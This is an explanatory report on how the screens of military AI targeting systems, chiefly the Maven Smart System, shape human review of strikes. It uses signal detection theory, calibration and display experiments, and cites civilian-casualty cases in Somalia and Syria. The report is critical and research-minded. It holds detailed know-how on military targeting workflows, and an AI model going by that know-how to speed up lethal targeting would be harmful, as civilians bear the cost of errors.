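# User interfaces for human control of military AI targeting systems, and their effect on the accuracy of targeting decisions

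## How an AI system's proposal reaches the person who decides on a strike

Armed forces increasingly use artificial intelligence to find and choose targets. The software combines aerial pictures, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports, picks out objects that look like military targets and shows them on a screen, where a person accepts or rejects them. That person is usually far from the place and knows little about it beyond what the screen shows. The design of the screen (what appears first, what is two clicks away, which buttons there are) can therefore affect whether a strike hits the right target. This became more urgent in 2026, when the United States used such software in its war with Iran. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International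 Studies, a Washington think tank.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or courses of action, which a person then accepts or rejects. Armies had such systems long before machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and people often cannot trace how an input led to an output. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross definition that the paper uses.

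A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon in that a human decides whether to strike, though both can use advanced software. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that a weapon system may use machine learning to detect and classify a target and still not be autonomous as such, provided an operator sees the result and decides whether to engage. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that the word "support" presupposes that the software helps, while in some cases it seems to diminish the human role.

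Following the international standard ISO 9241-110:2020, Puscas defines the interface as all the components of an interactive system that give users information and controls for specific tasks. The interface includes both hardware and software, such as an alert tone, the default zoom of a map, the order of a list and the button that cancels a strike.

Three roles recur below. The operator works at the system and reviews its output. The commander has the authority to approve a strike and is accountable for it. The developer is the company or agency that designs and builds the system, including its interface. In a real headquarters, a dozen people may share the operator's work, and several organisations may share the developer's.

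### The Maven Smart System

The developer's role can be mixed, as in Project Maven, the main American example. The Pentagon founded the project in 2017, when its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, joined shortly afterwards. The project covers a good deal of AI work, including the models that recognise objects in images. People see the results and act on them in the Maven Smart System, usually just called Maven.

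Several organizations build parts of Maven, so a given screen may have more than one designer. CSIS calls Palantir the system's prime software integrator, but the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced computer-vision models for it, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office now oversees it. A Marine Corps message describes a government-owned, contractor-operated platform whose data and "interfaces" belong to the Defense Department, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. "Interfaces" there seems to mean connections between data systems more than screens. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, had its own specialists make roughly 33 applications inside Maven in the first two weeks of the Iran war, by an official's count reported in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official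 says*. The tools described in that article were for logistics, not targeting.

Barrientos writes in *Pentagon Locks in Palantir's AI as Core Military Infrastructure* that the system combines "150+" data feeds. CSIS gives a figure of 179 for US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, in 2024. CSIS takes this figure from a book by the reporter Katrina Manson and adds that industry sources say the number has risen significantly since. The figure of 179 is the better one to use because it refers to a particular deployment and year. Neither figure shows how fresh or reliable the individual feeds are.

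One reason to put all this on one map is to save staff time. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, has said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says people once had to work across eight or nine separate systems by hand. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its most striking evidence is about productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. This comparison does not establish how often either cell chose the wrong target.

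Palantir has since added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Operators can question Maven in ordinary English, have it search documents they upload, and build assistants for particular jobs. A former Maven technology chief told Manson that such models can also take in thousands of image detections, look for patterns over time and help draft courses of action. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić* reports that people who spoke to the BBC described a similar process, in which language models received data from satellite pictures and drone footage, helped identify possible targets, and helped prepare one-page reports for superiors. A senior officer may see little besides that one-page report.

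Until the autumn of 2026 the language model was mainly Claude, made by Anthropic. Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that the department said on 5 October it had stopped using the company's products, although sources told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before. In Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that Claude has been replaced by models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models whose parameters are public, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. As a contractor, he has an interest in making the change look smooth. An operator who had learned where Claude's summaries tended to go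 wrong would have to learn this again for the new models, even though the screen might look exactly the same.

By the end of 2026, Maven was close to standard equipment in the US military. Every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run operations by region or function, uses it, according to Manson in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). A Pentagon official put the number of users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Since 1 October, all Marine Corps commands, including reserves, have been able to get accounts (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many Maven users track cargo or file situation reports and will never review a target.

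NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to the defence publisher Janes. Ukraine's forces use Maven against Russian attack drones, among other things, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that Poland signed a five-year contract late in 2026, worth about $300 million, that will bring Maven to every command and service branch. The Polish ministry says that an authorised person always decides whether to act. Other European countries are more reluctant. The Dutch forces want a European alternative by 2028, and Denmark has reportedly suspended its talks on Maven, according to Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir*.

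### One target record, from sensor to approval

The targeting cycle, which soldiers also call the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. Nadibaidze and colleagues list designating, identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving among its stages. The example below follows an invented record, T-114. Public accounts of Maven describe most of the screen functions in the example, but the place, vehicle and numbers are fictional. The example also presents the steps in a fixed order, whereas real staffs move back and forth between them.

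T-114 starts as video from a drone filming the edge of a town and radar data from a satellite that passed over the same spot that morning. Analysts could hardly review everything such sensors collect. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to get through a single day of its images. The operator sees the feeds laid over a map, can open any of them, and can ask the drone's crew for a closer look.

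Next, a computer-vision model, a program trained on labelled pictures, picks out a long vehicle beside a shed. A yellow box with the label "rocket launcher" appears around the vehicle on the operator's screen. The operator can confirm the label, correct it or dismiss it. If the model misses a second launcher under the trees, no box appears around it, and the operator will find it only by spotting it unaided in the video.

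The software then combines the detection with existing database records. An entry added four years ago lists the shed as an army vehicle depot. The operator sees one merged record with coordinates, a category and some history, perhaps with a language model's summary, and can open the source documents if the developer has provided a way to. The detection and the database entry appear to support each other, but both may be wrong. The army may have left the depot since the entry was added, and a passing lorry carrying long pipes can look a lot like a launcher from above.

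For fixed sites, the record often begins with an existing entry in the database rather than a new detection. Central Command keeps a target list that the US has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article about the American missile strike on a school in Minab. Albergotti's sources say AI currently helps mostly with unknown or moving targets.

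The operator nominates T-114 with a click or two, which adds it to a list of proposed targets. Other staff see the entry's label and map position, vet it against their own intelligence, and can pass it, hold it or send it back. Unless one of them reopens the video, they are checking the record without seeing the vehicle itself.

The operator chooses the weapon on the same screen. Maven's recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could carry out the strike, and the operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Albergotti describes planning by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes, and says the system can also help choose munitions. For T-114, the list might put a jet with a large bomb, six minutes away, above a drone with a small missile, fifteen minutes away. The small missile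 would endanger fewer people in the houses nearby, but if the ranking doesn't include that risk, the operator has to remember to consider it.

A military lawyer then reviews the proposal. The lawyer sees the record, the proposed weapon and any information the system has about civilians in the area, and can ask questions, request more evidence or advise against the strike. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions places the legal duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack, not on the lawyer alone. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but accepts the basic principles as binding customary law.

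Everyone who reviews T-114 must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets, and may direct an attack only at the latter. A launcher is a military target, but a lorry full of pipes is not. Reviewers must also do everything feasible to verify that the target matches its description in the record. States generally read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time. The interface affects what is practicable, because a check that takes ten seconds on one screen may take twenty minutes and a phone call on another. Reviewers must also weigh the civilian deaths, injuries and damage they expect against the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate, and refrain from the attack if the harm would be excessive. For T-114, that means weighing the expected harm to the families in the houses against the value of destroying one launcher. If it later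 becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

Finally the record reaches the commander as a short report with a recommended option and the lawyer's advice. The commander can approve, refuse, choose another option, or wait and ask for another look. Albergotti reports that human reviewers recheck the targets of planned strikes on fixed sites 24 to 48 hours beforehand, and that they commonly send anything odd to computer-vision software that compares newer and older satellite images. The software makes this comparison only if a person notices something first. After approval, the user orders the strike from the same interface and watches its effects through the same sensors. The assessment of those effects may put T-114 back on the list.

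Some versions of this chain are much shorter. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, based on conversations with Palantir in May 2026, that parts of the software behind Maven can run automatically up to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on over a phone or tablet link. In another example from the company, the software sends a message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only has to confirm by releasing the missile. These systems are still decision support rather than autonomous weapons because a person approves the target, even if only by tapping a tablet.

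## What makes a targeting decision accurate

An officer who calls a strike accurate may mean that the missile landed where it was aimed, that the object there was what the operator thought it was, or that the commander was right to judge that the law allowed the attack. A strike can easily meet some of these standards without meeting all of them. In the case of T-114, a missile could land within a metre of the coordinates and destroy a lorry full of pipes rather than a launcher. It could also destroy a real launcher but kill so many people in the nearby houses that the commander should have refused the strike.

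Engineers usually state a weapon's accuracy as its circular error probable, the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. Guided weapons do well on this measure, and "precision strike" often refers only to this. The targeting screen hardly affects this kind of accuracy unless it sends the weapon the wrong coordinates. What people see on the screen matters much more when they identify a target and judge whether attacking it is legal.

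An American drone strike on a pickup in Somalia on 1 April 2018 killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, who was 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), members of a special operations task force had watched live video of the truck and logged each time an "adult male" got in or out. They mistook the woman and the child for a man, an error that a more precise missile would not have corrected. The Pentagon's investigation acknowledged the two deaths but found that the task force had followed standard procedures.

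The display sometimes contributes to targeting errors. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from air strikes, describes an attack in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015 that killed a child. The people watching the video had seen someone dragging "an unknown heavy object". When reviewers later played the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television, they saw that the object was probably a smaller person. The reviewers presumably also had more time and a reason to look for a civilian, so the larger screen may not fully explain the difference.

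A correct identification can also lead to a wrong strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost an arm, and later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had been driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, the strike hit civilians, but a test of how well the model finds vehicles would still count it as a success because the model correctly detected a vehicle.

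### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, gives a way to count identification errors. An observer looks at a candidate and either calls it a target or does not. If the candidate is a lawful target, calling it a target is a hit and not doing so is a miss. If it is anything else, calling it a target is a false alarm and not doing so is a correct rejection.

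The hit rate is the share of real targets that the observer calls targets. The false-alarm rate is the share of everything else that the observer calls targets. Neither rate means much without the other, since an operator who approves every box on the screen never rejects a real target. The theory combines them into a measure called d' ("d-prime"):

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. The formula is based on a model in which each candidate gives the observer some amount of evidence that it is a target. This amount varies along a bell curve, and the curve for real targets is higher on the scale than the curve for everything else. If the two curves have the same width, d' is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations, and a d' of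 0 means the observer is guessing.

The observer must also decide how much evidence is enough to call something a target, a threshold known as the criterion. An operator with a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent has a d' of 2.56. If a commander then says that no launcher may get away, the operator might lower the criterion and catch 98 percent of the launchers, but with d' unchanged, the false-alarm rate would rise to about 31 percent. The operator would still distinguish launchers from lorries as well as before, but would need less evidence to call something a target.

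A developer can raise d', the measure of how well targets can be told apart from non-targets, with a sharper image or a second sensor. An order to be more careful, or a looser rule about whom to attack, mostly changes the criterion, which is how much evidence is needed to call something a target. The commander should set the criterion, because it determines how many wrong strikes to risk for each launcher caught. A developer who fixes it in software makes that choice for the commander.

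The theory suits identification better than it suits the whole legal judgement, because whether the long vehicle is a launcher is a matter of fact. The legal judgement also requires weighing whether the expected harm to the families next door would be excessive. Two conscientious commanders may disagree about that, and there is no established correct answer to score them against.

### One model and two reviewers

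Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, examines 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are military and 900 are not. If it classifies 90 percent of each group correctly, it proposes 90 of the military objects and 90 of the others to the operator. Half of the 180 proposals are therefore wrong, even though the classifier is 90 percent accurate. A program that never proposed anything would also be 90 percent accurate, because it would be right about the 900 candidates that are not military.

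Now a person reviews the 180 proposals. A careful reviewer rejects 80 percent of the false ones but also 10 percent of the true ones. A hasty reviewer rejects only 20 percent of the false ones and 2 percent of the true ones.

| | Military objects approved | Other things approved | Share of approvals that are correct | d' of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 | 90 | 50% | 2.56 |
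| Classifier and careful reviewer | 81 | 18 | 82% | 2.93 |
| Classifier and hasty reviewer | about 88 | 72 | 55% | 2.59 |

Every row uses the same model. With the hasty reviewer, a human has approved every strike, but the process is hardly better than the classifier alone at distinguishing military objects from other things. Compared with the hasty reviewer, the careful reviewer lets about seven more military objects go but approves 54 fewer attacks on other things.

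The hasty reviewer is both worse at telling the proposals apart and readier to approve them. Over the 180 proposals alone, the careful reviewer has a d' of 2.12 and the hasty one a d' of 1.21. If the careful reviewer kept the same ability but relaxed the criterion until 98 percent of the true proposals passed, about 47 percent of the false ones would pass too, and roughly two thirds of the approvals would be correct. So about half of the fall from 82 to 55 percent comes from readiness to approve, and the rest from failing to see the difference. Training a hasty reviewer to be stricter would therefore solve only part of the problem. (People have several reasons for letting false proposals through, and trusting the machine too much is one of them.)

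The share of military objects among the candidates matters just as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 were military, the same classifier would propose 9 of them, along with 99 candidates that were not military. The careful reviewer would approve about 8 of the military objects and 20 of the others, so only 29 percent of approvals would be correct. A system that did well against a column of tanks on a training ground can therefore do badly in a town with one launcher. Accuracy can also fall over the course of a war, as the obvious targets run out and the software keeps searching.

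The example probably overstates how well a careful reviewer would do. False proposals tend to be the lorries and sheds that look most like military objects, at least by the model's criteria, and a person who studies the same blurred picture will often make the same mistake. To reject 80 percent of them, a reviewer probably needs information that the model did not use, such as a view from another angle or a call to someone who knows the town. Confidence scores could also help if they accurately reflect how often the model is right.

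### The accuracy of Maven's models

Published accuracy figures for Maven mostly measure the model alone rather than the model and a person together. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. According to Airwars, it is also hindered by snow, dense foliage, decoys, and desert terrain where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The first models were worse, with detection accuracy in unfamiliar terrain under 30 percent and at times under 10, according to Manson's book on the project, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

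Nadibaidze and colleagues quote Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who claimed in 2024 that the agency's models "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking. His claim is hard to reconcile with the figures of 60 percent for models and 84 percent for humans, unless he meant newer models or easier images. The quoted remark includes no error rates or test conditions, and his agency produces some of the models.

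The figure "60 percent correct" is not enough to calculate d', because it does not separate hits from false alarms. All these numbers are also at least two years old, and computer vision has improved since, so they may considerably understate the performance of current models.

Even a current figure would not show how well people do with the model's help. A model that is right 60 percent of the time can help analysts who are right 84 percent of the time if it searches footage they would never have watched. It can also make them less accurate if they accept its wrong labels on footage they would have read correctly on their own. An armed force could find out which happens by having analysts judge the same images with and without the model, on the screen they use at work, and counting both kinds of error. The Ukrainian drone makers that Military Times interviewed all say they leave the final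 strike decision to a human operator because the risk to civilians is otherwise too high. How carefully the operator reviews that decision depends on what the operator can see and how much time the operator has.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published the most direct attempt so far to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's computer vision software arrived. The Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), cites Manson's reporting that the software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that US special forces used, in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Shabibi compared its records for the two years up to December 2017 with those for the two years after.

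Alleged strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from roughly 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

Most of the extra deaths came from the increase in strikes. Before Maven there were 0.39 recorded deaths per strike, and at that rate 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise to 0.52 deaths per strike. The increase in the share of harmful strikes from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on about 9 harmful strikes in the first period and somewhat over 30 in the second. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four if the underlying rate had not changed.

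Other things changed at the same time. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". Lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. In signal detection terms, the government lowered the criterion. That alone would produce more strikes and more false alarms, even if people could distinguish fighters from civilians as well as before. The rules also changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules.

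The strike on Luul Dahir Mohamed's pickup came after Maven was introduced. People misread live video under loosened rules, but a before-and-after count would include the deaths in Maven's total whether or not the software played any part. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

Civilian deaths are also an imperfect measure of how accurately forces identify targets. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review of 884 air operations in four countries by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism. The review linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm is acceptable. It also found that strikes at night caused the most civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, who used to work on civilian protection at the Pentagon, pointed out that forces may find a suspect more easily at home at night, when the family is there too.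 In such cases, striking at night improves identification but kills more civilians.

Measured accuracy also depends on who decides what counts as an error. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while the US military has confirmed five. In 2018 US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in the country and deemed two credible, according to a document that The Intercept (2019) obtained. The document and a former commander's remarks suggest that the command may have been classing all men of military age killed in air strikes as combatants. If so, its records counted some false alarms as hits, and a model or reviewer scored against those records would look more accurate than it was.

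The Airwars data have weaknesses too. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* explains that it can be hard to establish who carried out a strike in Somalia, where American, African Union and Turkish forces have all operated. The study's two minimums also add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than Airwars' low estimate of 91 for the whole campaign. That estimate includes only deaths that the US has confirmed or that Airwars considers to have at least "fair" reporting, so the study probably draws on a wider set of allegations.

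Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and that it leaves the military better prepared to win wars precisely and responsibly. The reply, as Bot Mutiny reports it, includes no figures, and the article has no response from the Pentagon. The article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI in enough cases, so its conclusion about cause is much weaker than its headline suggests. It does show that harm in Somalia did not fall after the software arrived in December 2017. This is little evidence about the current Maven interface, because the 2017 software was an early detection model for drone video and Palantir had not yet joined the project.

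### Claims that AI support spares civilians

Nadibaidze and colleagues quote the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which said in 2019 that using AI to analyze information faster and more broadly "may enable better decisions" under the laws of war and reduce risks to civilians. They suggest that software could, for example, estimate the damage a strike would do to a power plant, or warn civilians early enough for them to flee. Maven already draws blue boxes around no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. If somebody has put a clinic on the no-strike list, the blue box over it gives a reviewer a reason to reject the proposed target, which the video alone might not do. These benefits are all plausible, but the ICRC is right to say only that AI "may" bring them.

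Most accounts of actual operations don't measure accuracy. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, after a year of digital exercises, and that people had double-checked its recommendations. Her statement shows that the military used the system, but not how many of the strikes hit what the officers believed they were hitting, or how many recommendations the checkers rejected. In the worked example, the careful reviewer rejects 45 percent of the proposals and the hasty one 11 percent. A low rejection rate could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is really checking, and a sample of proposals with known answers would show which.

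*Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed Maven. It credits the system with "a meaningful impact on operations" but leaves out the details because the system is in operational use, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Ukrainian officials say that similar software helped their army to free several cities from Russian forces. Both claims may be true even if the number of wrong strikes has not changed.

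Speed can improve accuracy if people use the time it saves for checking. If software cuts the search for a launcher from an hour to five minutes, staff could use some of the remaining 55 minutes to send a drone to view the site from another side. They could instead use that time to find and approve eleven more targets. Even if each got as much scrutiny as the first and the error rate stayed the same, twelve times as many strikes would mean about twelve times as many mistakes.

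## Uncertainty, and how a screen shows or hides it

An operator with ten minutes to check T-114 needs to know which part of the record is doubtful, because each kind of problem calls for a different check. The picture may be poor, the vehicle may be ambiguous, the information may be old, or the model may never have been trained on scenes like this one.

Sensor error is the difference between a measurement and the true value. A drone's camera may place a vehicle eight metres from its actual position, or haze may blur the vehicle's outline. Taking another measurement usually helps reduce the error.

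An operator can be unsure what an object is even when the measurements are excellent. A sharp picture with exact coordinates may fit both a launcher and a lorry carrying pipes. The operator then needs a different kind of evidence, such as a view from the side or a report on what lorries in that town usually carry.

Data age is the time since anyone last checked the information behind a record against the real world. The drone video of T-114 may be minutes old and the radar data a few hours old, but the database entry on the depot is four years old. Someone has to look at the site again to update the entry, because studying it more closely can't show what has changed since.

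Uncertainty is hardest to show in unfamiliar conditions, because the model's own confidence is then a poor guide to its accuracy. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) notes that current target classifiers perform poorly in complex, changing settings that no training set fully covers. A typical classifier divides 100 percent among the classes it knows. If those are launcher, lorry and tank, it has to divide the 100 percent among those three even when the object is a fairground ride, perhaps giving launcher 90 percent.

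A score of 0.61 beside the words "rocket launcher" normally reflects only uncertainty about what type of object is in the image. It is a reasonable guide only if the image is recent, the sensor worked properly and the scene resembles the training images.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every score p,

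P(correct | score = p) = p

Suppose a developer checks 300 detections against known answers and sorts them by score.

| Model's score | Detections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 58 | 58% |
| 0.80 | 100 | 71 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The model's confidence score is nearly accurate at 0.60 but too high above that. An operator who sees 0.95 will expect one detection in twenty to be wrong, but one in five is. The average gap between the score and the actual result is about 9 percentage points. The developer could correct the display by showing 0.80 wherever the model produces 0.95, which would work as long as the pictures in the field resembled the test pictures.

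A well-calibrated score can still be useless to a reviewer. In the earlier example, a classifier proposed 180 objects, half of them military. If it gave every object a score of 0.5, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores would not help the reviewer decide which proposals to check first. If it instead gave 0.8 to 100 proposals, 80 of them military, and 0.125 to the remaining 80, 10 of them military, it would still be perfectly calibrated. A commander who approved only the proposals scored 0.8 would then approve 80 military objects and 20 others, which is almost exactly the careful reviewer's result.

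Calibration can also fail when the model stays the same but the proportion of military objects changes. In the town where only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were military, the same classifier proposed 108 objects, of which 9 were military. A score of 0.5 that was correct on the training ground would be about six times too high there.

### How a score of 0.61 becomes a red icon

Suppose the model gives T-114 a score of 0.61 and is well calibrated, so that 39 of every 100 detections with that score are wrong. The developer has set the display to show a solid red icon for anything above 0.60. T-114 now looks the same as a launcher with a score of 0.99, and a vehicle with a score of 0.59 doesn't appear. The operator can't tell that T-114 barely passed the threshold or see which detections fell just below it.

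The software then combines reports from several sensors into a track, a running record of one object. Suppose the video model gives another vehicle 0.9 for launcher and a radar model gives it 0.3. A simple average is 0.6, the same as if both models had given 0.6. Two scores of 0.6 just mean weak evidence, but a disagreement between 0.9 and 0.3 probably has a specific cause that the operator could look for, such as the radar picking up the shed instead of the vehicle. Once the software has merged the reports, the operator cannot tell the two cases apart.

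Merging sources can also produce more confidence than the evidence justifies. Suppose an object is initially equally likely to be a launcher or a lorry, and two independent sources each favour the launcher by four to one. The combined odds are sixteen to one, or 94 percent. But if one source is a video and the other is an analyst's note on that video, the note adds nothing, and the right figure is 80 percent.

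T-114 then goes into a ranked list, where its score of 0.61 puts it second, between vehicles with 0.63 and 0.60. If a slightly different video frame would typically move each score by 0.05, the top two would swap places about two times in five. The list still shows the three vehicles as first, second and third, and busy staff will probably start at the top.

Finally, someone writes "rocket launcher at army depot" in the one-page report for the commander, leaving out the score and the date of the depot entry. Nobody entered anything false, but the commander reads a 61 percent guess and a four-year-old note as fact.

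### Displays that keep the doubt visible

A graded icon changes its appearance with the model's confidence. The developer can blur it, fade it, or blend the symbols for hostile and friendly. *Where Are You?*, a study of location judgments on GPS-like displays, cites research by MacEachren and colleagues in which people found fuzziness and graded point size the most intuitive signs of uncertainty. Gardony and colleagues cite the same research but report a ranking of six methods with fuzziness first, size fifth and transparency last. So a developer who makes doubtful icons more transparent may have chosen one of the less intuitive methods. A faint icon is also harder to see, and operators might think the object is unimportant rather than uncertain.

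A range shows how far an estimate might be off. A screen can mark a vehicle's position with a circle instead of a point, and give a score as "0.5 to 0.7" instead of 0.61. The score range would also show that the order of the ranked list is mostly noise. But Gardony and colleagues note that even experts often misunderstand ranges drawn as error bars. They suggest using counts, such as eight filled dots out of ten, or animations in which each frame shows one outcome consistent with the data.

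A time stamp shows how old information is only if it records when someone last checked it. The software might mark T-114 "updated 09:14 today" because a new detection arrived then, although nobody has checked the depot in four years. The date may also change when a clerk corrects a spelling mistake. The screen has to give the date of the last check for each important fact, and the oldest date should be the most prominent.

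When sources conflict, the simplest solution is to show both. The screen can mark the track and show beside it that the video model rates a launcher as more likely, while the radar model rates a lorry as more likely. This takes more room than one merged number. A screen showing a town with 300 marked tracks would be unreadable, so the developer still has to decide which conflicts matter enough to mark.

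### Experiments on identification displays

In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) tested icons degraded by varying amounts, which were meant to represent different levels of uncertainty. Participants could sort, order and rank the icons in all five sets tested. Finger and Bisantz then put three of the sets on a simulated radar screen, where participants had to decide whether contacts were hostile or friendly. The screens showed degraded icons with numerical probabilities, normal icons with probabilities, or degraded icons alone. Participants who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

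The experiment is more than twenty years old. Because all three screens showed uncertainty in some form, it supports choosing an icon over a number but cannot establish that either is better than hiding the uncertainty. *Displaying uncertainty*, a later paper by Bisantz and colleagues, found few differences in performance between formats, but performance improved when the display gave the uncertainty more specifically. If that holds for targeting, the choice between blur and numbers matters less than having enough levels to separate 0.61 from 0.99.

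Wang, Jamieson and Hollands compared people who knew a system's reliability with people who did not. Their experiments were part of a Canadian defence project, which Bryant (2009) summarises in *Combat Identification (15au)*. They studied a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to the person it is aimed at. If that person wears a working transponder, the transponder responds and the device reports a friend. If there is no response, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken or missing.

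To measure reliance, the researchers calculated the best criterion for shooting, given the share of enemies and the payoffs, and compared it with each participant's own. In the simplest form of signal detection theory, a shooter should fire if the visual evidence favours "enemy" over "friend" by more than

β = (share of friends ÷ share of enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of missing an enemy)

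If 80 percent of the people who give no answer are enemies and both errors are equally bad, β is 0.25, and the shooter should fire even when the person looks somewhat more like a friend. If shooting a friend is instead twenty times as bad as failing to shoot an enemy, β is 5, and the person has to look much more like an enemy. The best use of the device therefore depends on how often "no answer" means an enemy, which the soldier cannot see in the signal itself.

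Participants had difficulty estimating that reliability. Their trust in the device depended on their beliefs about it, and their reliance depended on their trust, but the beliefs were often wrong. When the experimenters told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is the most direct evidence for showing uncertainty among the experiments described here. Bryant reports the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is hard to estimate how many wrong shots the information would prevent.

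Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then tested ways to display reliability. They compared a graphic that dims and breaks up as reliability falls with a continuous bar, and showed reliability either within the identification signal or separately. The degrading graphic increased sensitivity (d'), and the integrated display moved the decision criterion closer to its optimal value.

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, an experiment outside the laboratory, twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that reduced their vision by varying amounts. Their rifles had an identification aid that was either 100 or 60 percent reliable. Both the aid's reliability and the goggles significantly affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, but neither significantly affected how many threats they missed. The experiment did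 not test a display of uncertainty, but it suggests that not knowing an aid is unreliable leads soldiers to shoot at friendly targets.

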